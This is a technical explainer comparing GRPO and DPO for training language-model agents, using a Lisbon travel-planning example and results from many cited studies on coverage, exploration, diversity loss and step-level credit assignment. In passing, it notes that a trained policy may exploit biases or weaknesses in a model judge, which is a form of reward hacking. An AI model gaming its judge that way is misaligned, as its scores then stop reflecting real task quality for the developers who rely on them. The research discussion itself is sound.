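Online DPO can't rely on stored judgments because each new pair of responses needs its own judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample several responses, score them all with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. It lists the need for a reward model as a drawback of online DPO.

Human judges can't realistically keep up. Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs lasted 1,500 updates with 32 prompts in each, so something had to tell good responses from bad 48,000 times. At one minute per verdict, a person would need 800 hours. Lisbon plans take longer to check, so judging them would take far more time.

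The judge doesn't have to produce numbers, though. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which studies how to choose pairs for online DPO, a language model labels one response in each fresh pair as better. This is useful when a judge can compare two travel plans more reliably than it can grade them. But any bias in the judge now affects the entire run, and the policy has thousands of chances to exploit it.

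Offline DPO often relies on a scorer too. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent offline by generating several attempts at each task and pairing the two highest-scoring with the two lowest-scoring, which produced about 21,000 pairs. This approach has the same reward problem as GRPO, but the developer can inspect the scores, or pay experts to correct them, before training starts.

Semi-online training is a practical compromise because generation and scoring can happen in large batches between rounds of training. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) adopted it for protein design for this reason, citing Lanchantin and colleagues' results. The model generates a batch of sequences, several predictors score their properties, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs for a number of steps before the next batch.

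### What this leaves open for agents

Lanchantin and colleagues' study used only single-turn tasks, in which the model wrote one response to a prompt and no environment reacted. Old data could be a bigger problem for an agent, because its stored attempts don't include how the environment responds to actions it has learned since. The 100 updates that did no harm in mathematics might be too many for an agent.

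Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit agents because the model could keep learning while long attempts are still running. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The nearest evidence so far comes from ETO, which collected new attempts from the agent between rounds of DPO. The agent stopped improving after one or two rounds.

Even when both methods train online, several differences remain:

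- GRPO needs a number for every attempt, while online DPO can work with a judge that only picks the better of two.
- GRPO trains on the whole group. Online DPO usually trains on one pair and discards the rest, which takes less memory during the update.
- DPO pushes less on a pair as the model learns to separate it, while GRPO keeps pushing for as long as the model produces both good and bad attempts.
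- DPO's loss has the reference model built in, while GRPO can do without one.
- DPO's loss makes no assumption about who wrote the attempts, so it can use older ones or an expert's. GRPO can use older attempts only while the model has changed little since it wrote them.
- Luck in the environment makes GRPO's updates noisier, but the noise averages out over many attempts. In DPO, luck leaves the extra term that Xiong and colleagues found.

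The last two differences hardly matter for a math problem with one answer. They matter more when attempts are long and expensive, which makes reusing them attractive, and when other people or live websites partly determine the outcome.

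## Which method can find behaviour the model rarely shows?

Stored attempts can't show the results of actions that none of them contain. Fresh attempts are also limited, because the model generates them and can be rewarded only for behaviour it happens to produce.

Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know, in case some turn out better than its usual ones. A game-playing program can explore by pressing random buttons, but random tokens only produce gibberish, so a language model explores by sampling from its own probabilities. Training therefore mostly amplifies behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally.

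Online training can still reach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Suppose 1% of Lisbon attempts check gradients on the map, and 1% of those go on to look for trams that avoid the climbs. At first, one attempt in 10,000 does both. If checking gradients improves the score by itself, online training might make the model do it in half of all attempts, and then one attempt in 200 would do both. In a fixed dataset from the starting model, the rate stays at about one in 10,000.

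### What the data must contain

Researchers use the word coverage for the condition that the data contain the behaviours a good policy would use. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it for responses written by the reference model. The data cover a policy $\pi$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for some constant $C$ that isn't too large. If a good policy would write a certain plan half the time and the reference model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, $C$ must be at least 5,000.

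Global coverage requires the reference model to write every possible response reasonably often. Local coverage requires this only for responses from policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage. Local coverage is enough for a method that fits a reward model to the same data and then trains online with a KL penalty.

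In the counterexample, the reference model writes plans A and B equally often and never writes plan C. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the best policy writes A almost every time. Suppose also that the rewards implied by the DPO-trained model are too low by 0.1 for both A and B. The difference between them is still correct, so DPO's loss does not correct the error. But each plan's probability is only $e^{-0.1/0.1} = 0.37$ times what it should be, and the other 63% goes to plan C, which no judge has seen. In online training, the model would start writing plan C, and the KL penalty would push plan C's probability back down.

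In the proof, the reference model gives plan C a probability of exactly zero, which makes the penalty infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, so the penalty is finite. The guarantee for online training also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, because a huge score for plan C could otherwise outweigh the penalty. It also requires a KL penalty, which many GRPO systems omit.

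Gaps in the data don't always prevent a model from learning a good behaviour, because models generalise. If judges prefer a plan with one steep climb to a plan with three, training may also make the model favour a plan with none, even if the data contain no such plan. Song and colleagues show that DPO can extrapolate correctly like this when responses share features, but without shared features it may raise the probability of a bad response instead.

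They also tested a hybrid called HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with DPO's loss and measures the KL penalty on fresh responses that nobody judges. On summaries of Reddit posts by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO's win rate was 50.5% and DPO's was 44.4%. HyPO's divergence from the reference model was also lower, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO. Fresh responses therefore have some value even without new judgments, although HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO.

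### Recognising a good plan and writing one

Coverage may be only part of the explanation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if a reward model learns from the same stored comparisons as DPO, scoring fresh attempts with it adds no new information about what people prefer. They prove that online and offline training should reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and the optimisation is exact.

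In their experiments, online training still did better than offline training, by 10 to 12 points of win rate across different amounts of data. Both versions used DPO's loss, the same starting model and the same human comparisons of summaries. For the online version, the model also wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. Because both versions used the same kind of regularisation, Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage accounts for the whole gap.

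One explanation is that online training helps when judging is simpler than generating. In a maze, for example, a model can recognise a good route by learning only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the route it needs the right direction at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and online training then finds behaviour that satisfies it, whereas offline DPO has to learn the directions from the comparisons themselves.

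If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when generating is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, online training added about one point at most. It added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a summary written by a person. A model needs that person's summary to judge by ROUGE-L, and if it has the summary, it can output it.

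Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage for agents, but they didn't test agents. The prediction seems plausible for the Lisbon request, since measuring the climb between stops is easier than finding a route without climbs. However, even a judge that can recognise such a route can't reward it until the agent produces one.

### One success in a hundred attempts

If an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is $1 - 0.99^8 = 7.7\%$. The chances for other rates and group sizes are:

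| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |

If the reward is pass-or-fail and the agent succeeds on 1% of attempts, more than nine in ten GRPO groups provide no training signal because every attempt in them fails. Online DPO also has to skip those groups if it pairs passes with failures. The agent would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

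Such requests are common. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, sampled answers to a standard set of mathematics problems from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model needed at least eight attempts to produce its first correct answer on more than 28% of the problems. At the other extreme, when all eight attempts pass, the agent may have settled on one adequate approach, and a pass-or-fail reward gives it no extra credit for finding a better one.

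A judge that ranks attempts can get a signal from either kind of group. Suppose all eight Lisbon plans fail and the ranks become scores from 7 down to 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29, so the advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53.

Roughly, ranking makes a behaviour more likely if attempts that include it tend to rank above other attempts at the same request. This helps when higher-ranked failures are also closer to success. A plan that is €20 over budget but avoids the hills should rank above one that ignores the hills, and learning from that difference should bring the agent closer to a plan that passes.

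Ranking failed attempts can push training in the wrong direction when an agent's attempts have to look worse before they succeed. An agent that has just started checking hill gradients might use up its turns on the map and hand in an unfinished plan. A judge would probably rank it below seven polished plans that never mention hills, and training would make checking gradients even rarer. A pass-or-fail reward would not have discouraged the checking, since all eight plans fail and would score the same. If the judge can't tell the failures apart, the ranks are random, but GRPO still turns them into advantages from +1.53 to −1.53.

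### Why attempts become more alike

GRPO can also make rare successes rarer. Suppose the Lisbon agent has two approaches that always pass. It uses the common one in 20% of attempts and the rare one in 1%, and its other attempts fail in many different ways. Both approaches have the same advantage, but training reinforces the common one twenty times as often because it appears more often.

In a simplified model, each plan has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average update to a plan's score is then its probability times its advantage. Before division by the standard deviation, this update is $0.20 \times 0.79 = 0.158$ for the common approach and $0.01 \times 0.79 = 0.008$ for the rare one. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the common approach gains enough to make the rare one less likely, even though the rare one always passes. Real networks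 share weights between plans, so the effect may be weaker or stronger.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found a similar pattern in a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They sampled 32 proofs of each theorem and compared the probability of each correct proof before and after GRPO. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the rarest correct ones. The number of distinct proofs the model produced also fell steadily. The researchers suspect that the bias towards likely proofs comes from the optimiser rather than GRPO's objective, which doesn't inherently favour them.

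Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives less credit to correct proofs that the model already finds likely:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and the most likely attempt in the group has rank 1. If two of eight attempts are correct, and they are the most and least likely in the group, their rewards are 0.78 and 1 respectively. Their advantages are then +1.43 and +2.00, instead of +1.73 each.

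He and colleagues counted how many of 9,600 training theorems the model proved within 32 attempts during a single pass through the data. The untrained model proved 7,707, and ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. A version with the unlikeliness reward, a stronger KL penalty and two rounds of updates per batch proved 8,065. The extra updates help because the likely proofs soon reach the clipping limit, so later updates act on rare ones. Two rounds without the unlikeliness reward reached 8,008, but each extra round added about 70 seconds per batch. The stronger KL penalty alone kept the model from getting worse at large numbers of attempts but didn't improve it much.

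The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered success on the first one or two attempts. It also depends on a checker that can't be fooled. With a model judge, a rare high-scoring plan might exploit a weakness in the judge, and the extra reward would make the agent learn that exploit faster.

### Where better attempts can come from

AdaRoll-GRPO, by Moradi Kalarde and colleagues, keeps the total number of attempts fixed but moves some from easier questions to harder ones. It assigns attempts one at a time, estimating each question's success rate as (passes + 1)/(attempts + 2) and using a table computed before training to choose the next question. The table is designed to produce varied scores on every question in the batch. For instance, with 16 attempts for four questions, two questions that quickly produce both a pass and a failure might get two attempts each, leaving twelve for the other two.

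This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 11.2 points in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, four datasets and three versions of GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and plain GRPO, accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 42.6% to 48.6%. Gains tended to be larger when the questions varied more in difficulty.

The method can't do much for nearly impossible tasks. Going from eight attempts to twelve raises the chance of at least one success from 57% to 72% if the success rate is 10%, but only from 7.7% to 11.4% if it is 1%. All the tests were on single-turn reasoning. An agent would have to finish each long attempt before the method could choose the next task, which could slow training considerably.

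**Attempts from smaller models.** Raising the sampling temperature increases variety by making unlikely tokens more likely, but it adds randomness at every token. If each token has a 1% chance of leaving the original line of reasoning, fewer than 1% of attempts are still on it after 500 tokens. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* that a smaller model from the same family provides better variety, because it differs from the larger one consistently throughout an attempt. On competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model did worse than an 8-billion-parameter one with a single attempt, but did better when both had 32 or more.

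At the start of training, a frozen small model writes all the attempts from which the larger model learns. Its share then falls steadily to zero by the halfway point. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model helping an 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy was 23.8% on AIME 2024 and 22.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.0% and 12.1% for ordinary GRPO. When Xu and colleagues filtered the small model's attempts to be no more diverse than the large model's, the scores fell to 14.7% and 12.0%, so the benefit seems to come from diversity. When the larger model learned only from the small model's attempts throughout training, it improved quickly at first but then got worse as it moved further from the small model.

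Xu and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It scored 64.2% with the 1.7-billion-parameter helper and 67.8% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 63.9% for ordinary GRPO. But all the training was on mathematics, where a checker can identify the helper's many wrong answers. On a task like the Lisbon request, a judge would have to separate useful variety from mistakes.

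Successes are rare on long tasks because many steps have to go right. If an agent makes each of ten necessary choices correctly 60% of the time, it succeeds in only 0.6% of attempts. *AgentGym-RL* starts training with a low limit on the number of turns and raises it in stages. In a web-search environment, a fixed limit of ten turns brought faster early progress than a limit of five, but training then collapsed. With five turns, training was stable but performance levelled off. Raising the limit gradually gave the best final performance.

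Compared with the same framework's ordinary training, the rising turn limit improved a 7-billion-parameter model's scores from 34.0 to 38.3 on search, from 50.5 to 57.0 on ScienceWorld and from 89 to 91 on a crafting game. But the first limit can't be too low. If a task needs eight turns and the agent may take only five, every attempt fails and the group provides no training signal.

Expert demonstrations can supply behaviour that the model never produces by itself. If imitating them raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 7.7% to 57%. Without imitation first, DPO on an agent's own mostly bad attempts can make the agent worse, as happened with ETO on WebShop.

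Unlike GRPO, DPO can use an expert's attempt directly. But its loss only makes that attempt more likely relative to the rejected one, so imitation is still a sensible first step. Demonstrations aren't always necessary, though. The 7-billion-parameter model in *AgentGym-RL* learned without them, even though its ScienceWorld score before training was only 1.5.

**A bonus for exploring.** Online DPO normally samples from the current model, so it finds a good response only if that model happens to produce one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even when there are only two possible responses. For a small $\beta$, there are starting models from which online DPO has a substantial chance of staying well short of the best policy for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one comparison each. That is about 260 rounds if $\beta$ is 0.02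 and 134,000 if it is 0.01. A small $\beta$ allows the best policy to be very different from the starting model, so the best response may be one the starting model almost never writes.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the loss that online DPO minimises:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{\tau}_i)$$

Each $\tilde{\tau}_i$ is an attempt by the reference model from an earlier round, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus lowers the probability of what the reference model usually writes, which leaves more probability for everything else. In each round, a judge compares an attempt by the current model with one by the reference model. DPO's part of the loss then reinforces an unusual attempt if the judge finds it better and discourages it if the judge finds it worse.

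Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies, not on how well the starting model covers them. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. The proof assumes the environment has no randomness, for the same reason that randomness is a problem in multi-turn DPO, so it doesn't apply to an agent that uses live websites.

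### New ability or more reliable ability?

Researchers often test whether training added new abilities by giving the trained and untrained models many attempts at each task and counting the tasks each model solves at least once. This measure is called pass@N, where N is the number of attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as N grows.

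This happened in experiments by He and colleagues. Ordinary GRPO clearly improved their theorem prover when it had between 1 and 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the prover did worse than before training. They cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues that found the same pattern in reasoning models more generally. A calculation by He and colleagues shows why ordinary training can miss gains in pass@512. Suppose training makes correct proofs 20% more likely. If the model's success rate was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 doesn't visibly change. If it was 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@512 therefore means reinforcing the rare proofs that GRPO tended to neglect.

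In other tests, however, the trained model still led when both models had many attempts. DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover solved 51.2% of miniF2F, a standard set of theorems, within 128 attempts, compared with 49.2% for the model it started from. In *AgentGym-RL*, trained agents still led at 64 attempts, by 5.5% on search and about 7% on ScienceWorld. But the ScienceWorld lead is small compared with the rise from 1.5 to 57.0 on single attempts, so most of that rise probably came from greater reliability. The untrained agent might have closed the remaining gap with more attempts.

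The evidence suggests that ordinary GRPO mainly improves reliability, and that it can add some ability when training samples include rare successes. The theorem-proving experiments used proofs of at most 512 tokens, and He and colleagues caution that results may differ for long reasoning with planning and backtracking.

Greater reliability matters more for the Lisbon agent than for a theorem prover. A computer can pick the one correct proof out of 512, but nobody has a dependable way to pick the best of 512 travel plans, so an agent that writes a good plan once in 500 attempts is of little use. The loss of variety still matters if training continues, because later updates can only reinforce plans the agent still writes. A developer can watch for this loss during training, as He and colleagues did, by counting how many different solutions the model produces at each step.

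## How is credit shared among the steps of an attempt?

Even after an agent happens to take a useful step, training still has to distinguish that step from the ones around it. Suppose the Lisbon agent can also book hotels, and one of its attempts takes twenty steps, starting with eleven sensible searches. At step 12 it books a hotel at the top of a long staircase, nothing it does afterwards repairs the mistake, and the plan fails. Credit assignment means working out which steps caused the result, in this case step 12.

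Within a single update, neither basic GRPO nor basic DPO distinguishes between the steps of an attempt. If two of eight attempts pass, GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −0.58 and applies it to all twenty steps. Trajectory-level DPO pairs the failed attempt with a better one and pushes down the probability of all twenty steps with the same weight, $\beta(1-P)$. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that this uniform weighting makes trajectory-level DPO inefficient on long tasks.

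Both methods can still learn which steps matter, because the errors average out. In GRPO, when two of eight attempts pass, a step that all eight take gets a total push of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0. If four of the eight look up tram fares, and this has no effect on the outcome, then in 43% of such groups the two passing attempts will either both include the lookup or both lack it. The lookup then gets a total push of +2.31 or −2.31 by chance. These pushes cancel over many groups, but the agent has to complete many long attempts first.

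### Whole attempts or single steps

Comparing whole attempts doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, but each comparison is based on the final plan, which is what the developer cares about. Judging a single step requires estimating how well the attempt would go after that step compared with the alternatives. The direct way to do this is to return to that point and let the agent finish several times. Five reruns after each of twenty steps add 100 partial attempts to the original one.

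Five reruns also give only a rough estimate of how often a step leads to success. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the average of five results has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A developer needs about 200 reruns of each step to tell one that leads to success 60% of the time from one that leads to success 50% of the time. A judge can label steps without reruns but may mistake a useful step for an error.

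In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often uniform credit rewards the wrong steps. They used expert annotations to build a graph of valid moves for each task, and called an action unreasonable if it wasn't in the graph. In successful GRPO attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 41.6% of actions on ALFWorld and 39.6% on WebShop were unreasonable, and GRPO reinforced them all. Some may have been sensible moves that no expert recorded, so these figures are probably a little high.

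Unreasonable steps can lower an agent's chance of success even when they leave the environment unchanged. Ding and colleagues took one ALFWorld attempt and sampled 50 continuations from the same point. The agent succeeded in 82% of them when the history was clean and in 58% when it included four unreasonable steps. This is a single case, but it suggests that a successful attempt containing unreasonable steps is a less useful training example than one without them.

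### Comparing actions from the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same place, such as a page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats to get step-level comparisons without any reruns. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that the agent took from the same environment state, across attempts and within them, and compares what followed. Each action's return is its later rewards, discounted by how long they took to arrive:

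$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega A^{\text{step}}_t$$

$A^{\text{attempt}}$ is GRPO's usual advantage. $A^{\text{step}}_t$ applies the same formula to the returns of actions taken from the same state. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

In their WebShop example, one attempt reaches a page of results, clicks the second item, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. Another attempt clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the purchase earns a reward of 1:

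| Action from the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Attempt advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the first item | 0.90 | +0.91 | +1.00 | +1.91 |
| Click the second item | 0.73 | +0.48 | +1.00 | +1.48 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −1.39 | −1.00 | −2.39 |

GRPO would give +1 to both clicks in the successful attempt. GiGPO ranks the correct click above the wrong one, but only because the wrong click delayed the purchase, and it still reinforces the wrong click.

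Feng and colleagues trained every method with the same settings and, for the group-based methods, eight attempts per task. Average success rates over three runs, in percent, were:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

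GiGPO achieved these gains without extra attempts or a second model, and its calculations added about half a second to a training iteration of 363 seconds. Other teams have reproduced the ALFWorld result with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8% for GRPO and 85.5% for GiGPO, and Ding and colleagues found a larger gap.

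GiGPO relies on repeated states and reduces to GRPO when there are none. On ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of its step groups contained only one action. Early in training, many groups were very large because the agent kept looping. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight members, which suggests that all eight attempts were following similar routes. On live websites, however, the Lisbon agent would rarely see exactly the same hotel listing twice.

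Grouping steps by matching states can also mislead. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives an ALFWorld example in which an agent visits the same countertop twice, empty-handed both times. It had already found and moved the target object before one visit but not the other. The right next action differs, but a method that groups steps only by the current scene puts both visits in one group.

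### Using an expert's route

ProAS, the method that Ding and colleagues built on their graph, changes GRPO's advantages in two ways. In attempts with a positive advantage, unreasonable actions get zero instead. In attempts with a negative advantage, each step's share of the blame depends on $D_t$, the number of steps from $t$ onwards that make no progress:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{D_t}{\bar{D}}\,A$$

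where $\bar{D}$ is the average of $D_t$ over the attempt. Suppose that none of the nine steps from the bad Lisbon booking onwards makes progress. Then $D_t$ is 9 for the booking and falls to 1 by the last step. It is also 9 for all eleven searches before the booking, because they too have nine useless steps ahead of them. The average is 7.2, so the booking and the eleven good searches each get −0.72 and the last step gets −0.08. ProAS rightly spares the late steps, but it blames the good early ones more than GRPO does.

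This may not matter much, because most of the benefit comes from the other change. When Ding and colleagues went back to rewarding unreasonable steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld fell by 15.4 points, compared with only 3.7 when they went back to uniform blame. Removing the blame from all reasonable steps in failed attempts lowered success by 14.1 points, probably because this no longer discouraged loops of valid but useless steps, such as opening the same drawer again.

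The main results, again averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3 | 57.0 | 80.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO with ProAS | 87.0 | 64.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| GiGPO | 90.1 | 64.3 | 93.8 | 70.3 |
| GiGPO with ProAS | 91.9 | 66.7 | 94.3 | 70.1 |

GRPO with ProAS used the same number of attempts as plain GRPO, but it also had expert annotations. GiGPO, which didn't use those annotations, did better on ALFWorld than GRPO with ProAS, and adding ProAS to GiGPO made almost no difference at 7 billion parameters. A graph built from a 7-billion-parameter model's successful attempts worked nearly as well as the experts' graph, and the smaller model scored 83.6% on ALFWorld with it. So ProAS can work without human experts if there are successful attempts to build the graph from.

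Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, rely on the expert even more, cutting an expert's plan into single-step problems. At each step, the agent sees the situation and proposes several next actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's action and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains on each step separately, so the agent doesn't have to run long attempts and there is no credit to divide among steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a 70% success rate on long planning tasks and did better than models of up to 14 billion parameters without this training.

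Completing the plan in the fewest steps requires matching the expert every time, so small errors compound. An agent that matches 98% of the time completes a twenty-step plan without a deviation in 67% of attempts, and one that matches 95% of the time does so in 36%. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this probability after training:

$$P^{\text{trained}} \ge P^{\text{ref}} - 4\delta T$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps left, and $\delta$ is the most the agent's behavior may differ between a new situation and the most similar training situation. Even with $\delta = 0.01$, the bound allows success to fall by 80 percentage points when twenty steps are left, so it guarantees little.

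The method also assumes that each task has one shortest solution and that the environment is predictable. In Lisbon, several hotels may be equally good, and the agent would get no reward for choosing one that the expert didn't. It would get no practice recovering from a bad booking either, since the expert never makes one.

### Preference pairs that start partway through

DPO can focus on a particular step if both attempts in a pair share everything before it. IPR, a 2024 method, builds such pairs from an expert's attempt. At each step, the agent takes over from the expert, chooses its own action and continues to the end. The pair consists of the expert's remaining steps and the agent's remaining steps. If the agent takes over at step 12 and books the wrong hotel, the eleven searches before it are shared history, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes them. However, the loss still lowers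 the probability of every action the agent took after the booking.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, add an intermediate level with a method called hierarchical preference learning (HPL). GPT-4o divides the expert's attempt into subtasks, such as finding an apple or heating it. From the start of each subtask, the agent attempts the same number of steps as the expert took, and the two segments form a pair in which the expert's is preferred. HPL trains the agent on these pairs, IPR's pairs and pairs of whole attempts, and also trains it to imitate the expert directly.

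Gao and colleagues estimate how good each segment is by running the agent five times from the point where the segment ends. They use the estimates to order the training data. The agent trains first on short segments where the expert's version is clearly better, then on longer segments and closer comparisons.

They tested HPL on ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, a set of database tasks. The first two columns average six measures across the three benchmarks, and all figures are averages over three runs:

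| Method | Average, 1.5B | Average, 7B | Unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.0 | 60.9 | 73.6 |
| ETO (whole attempts) | 55.4 | 63.5 | 77.9 |
| IPR (step pairs) | 55.5 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| HPL, three equal segments | 58.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| HPL, segments chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 | 84.1 |

IPR barely improves on comparing whole attempts, which suggests that its extra precision and noise roughly cancel out. HPL does better, mostly on ALFWorld, and removing its segment loss hurt its results more than removing either of the other two preference losses. The order of the training data also matters. In one test with the 7-billion-parameter model, HPL averaged 67.8 with the full schedule and 65.3 with all the data mixed together, so the schedule may account for more than half of HPL's lead over IPR.

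HPL used more computation than ETO. It ran the agent five extra times after every segment, on both sides of each pair, and used GPT-4o to find the segment boundaries. Gao and colleagues don't report how ETO performs with the same number of environment runs.

They also offer a proof that segments can have much lower variance than whole attempts or single steps, with at most a small extra bias $\epsilon$. The proof requires segments of length

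$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are 0.1, and $R_{\max}$ is 1, then $k$ is 29, which is longer than the entire Lisbon attempt. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $k$ is 528. The experiments used a single reward at the end, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ close to 1, and some of them used segments of three steps. The case for segments therefore rests on the experiments rather than the proof.

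Truong and colleagues get step-level pairs without an expert or reruns. Their agent makes four fresh attempts at each task, and the best and worst form a pair. An algorithm then matches steps between the two attempts, in order, based on whether they use the same action and tool and how much their stored notes overlap. The training objective averages the DPO loss over the matched pairs of steps and adds the usual loss over whole attempts.

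The matching doesn't reveal which step was wrong, because every step of the better attempt counts as better than its match, including the eleven good Lisbon searches. But it gives each pair of steps its own weight, whereas in whole-trajectory DPO all the steps share one. Once the model has learned to separate one pair of steps, training stops adjusting the model on that pair and concentrates on the others. A further change, which Truong and colleagues call fair weighting, multiplies each loss by $(1-P)^2$ to reduce the influence of easy pairs even more.

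They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on Bamboogle and 2Wiki, which require combining facts from several searches, on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and on AIME 2024:

| Method | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| With matched steps | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| With matched steps and fair weighting | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
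| Flow-GRPO (same reward for every step) | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |

The first three rows appear to use the same number of attempts, so the gain from matched steps probably didn't come from extra attempts. The gain is large, but the paper gives no error margins, and on AIME it amounts to four problems out of 30. The theory is weaker than for whole attempts because matched steps usually come from different states, so DPO's normalising terms don't cancel.

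### Learning step rewards from whole-attempt preferences

Although DPO gives every step of an attempt the same label, it learns to credit steps differently. In a predictable environment, the log-ratio it learns for each turn converges to $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, how much the action improves or worsens the expected result. In principle, a model trained with DPO on whole attempts can therefore score individual steps. Two methods use such a model as a scorer for training the agent, rather than as the agent itself.

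*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses stored attempts to train a scorer that rates each turn. Its benchmark, ColBench, has an agent work with a simulated person to write a Python function or design a web page. The opening request leaves out important details, so the agent has to ask questions, and it gets a score only at the end. The scorer learns from pairs of whole conversations with a DPO-style loss, and its score for a turn is the average log-ratio per token. The agent then writes 16 candidate replies for each turn, the scorer ranks them, and ordinary DPO trains the agent on a pair with one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half.

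The scorer has an advantage that the agent lacks, because it sees the reference solution during training. It can tell that a question about edge cases is useful because it knows that the solution depends on them. All the methods below started from Llama-3.1-8B and the same stored conversations:

| Method | Programming tasks solved | Web pages preferred to GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 28.2% | 38.6% |
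| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% | – |

Both methods used the same stored data, but SWEET-RL's scorer was also given the reference solution. Without it, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO, so the extra information seems to matter more than the step-level scores. SWEET-RL also did worse when only 3,000 conversations were available, because the scorer needs enough data to become reliable. A Lisbon request has no reference solution, but a developer could give the scorer facts that the agent has to discover, such as the steepness of every street near the hotel.

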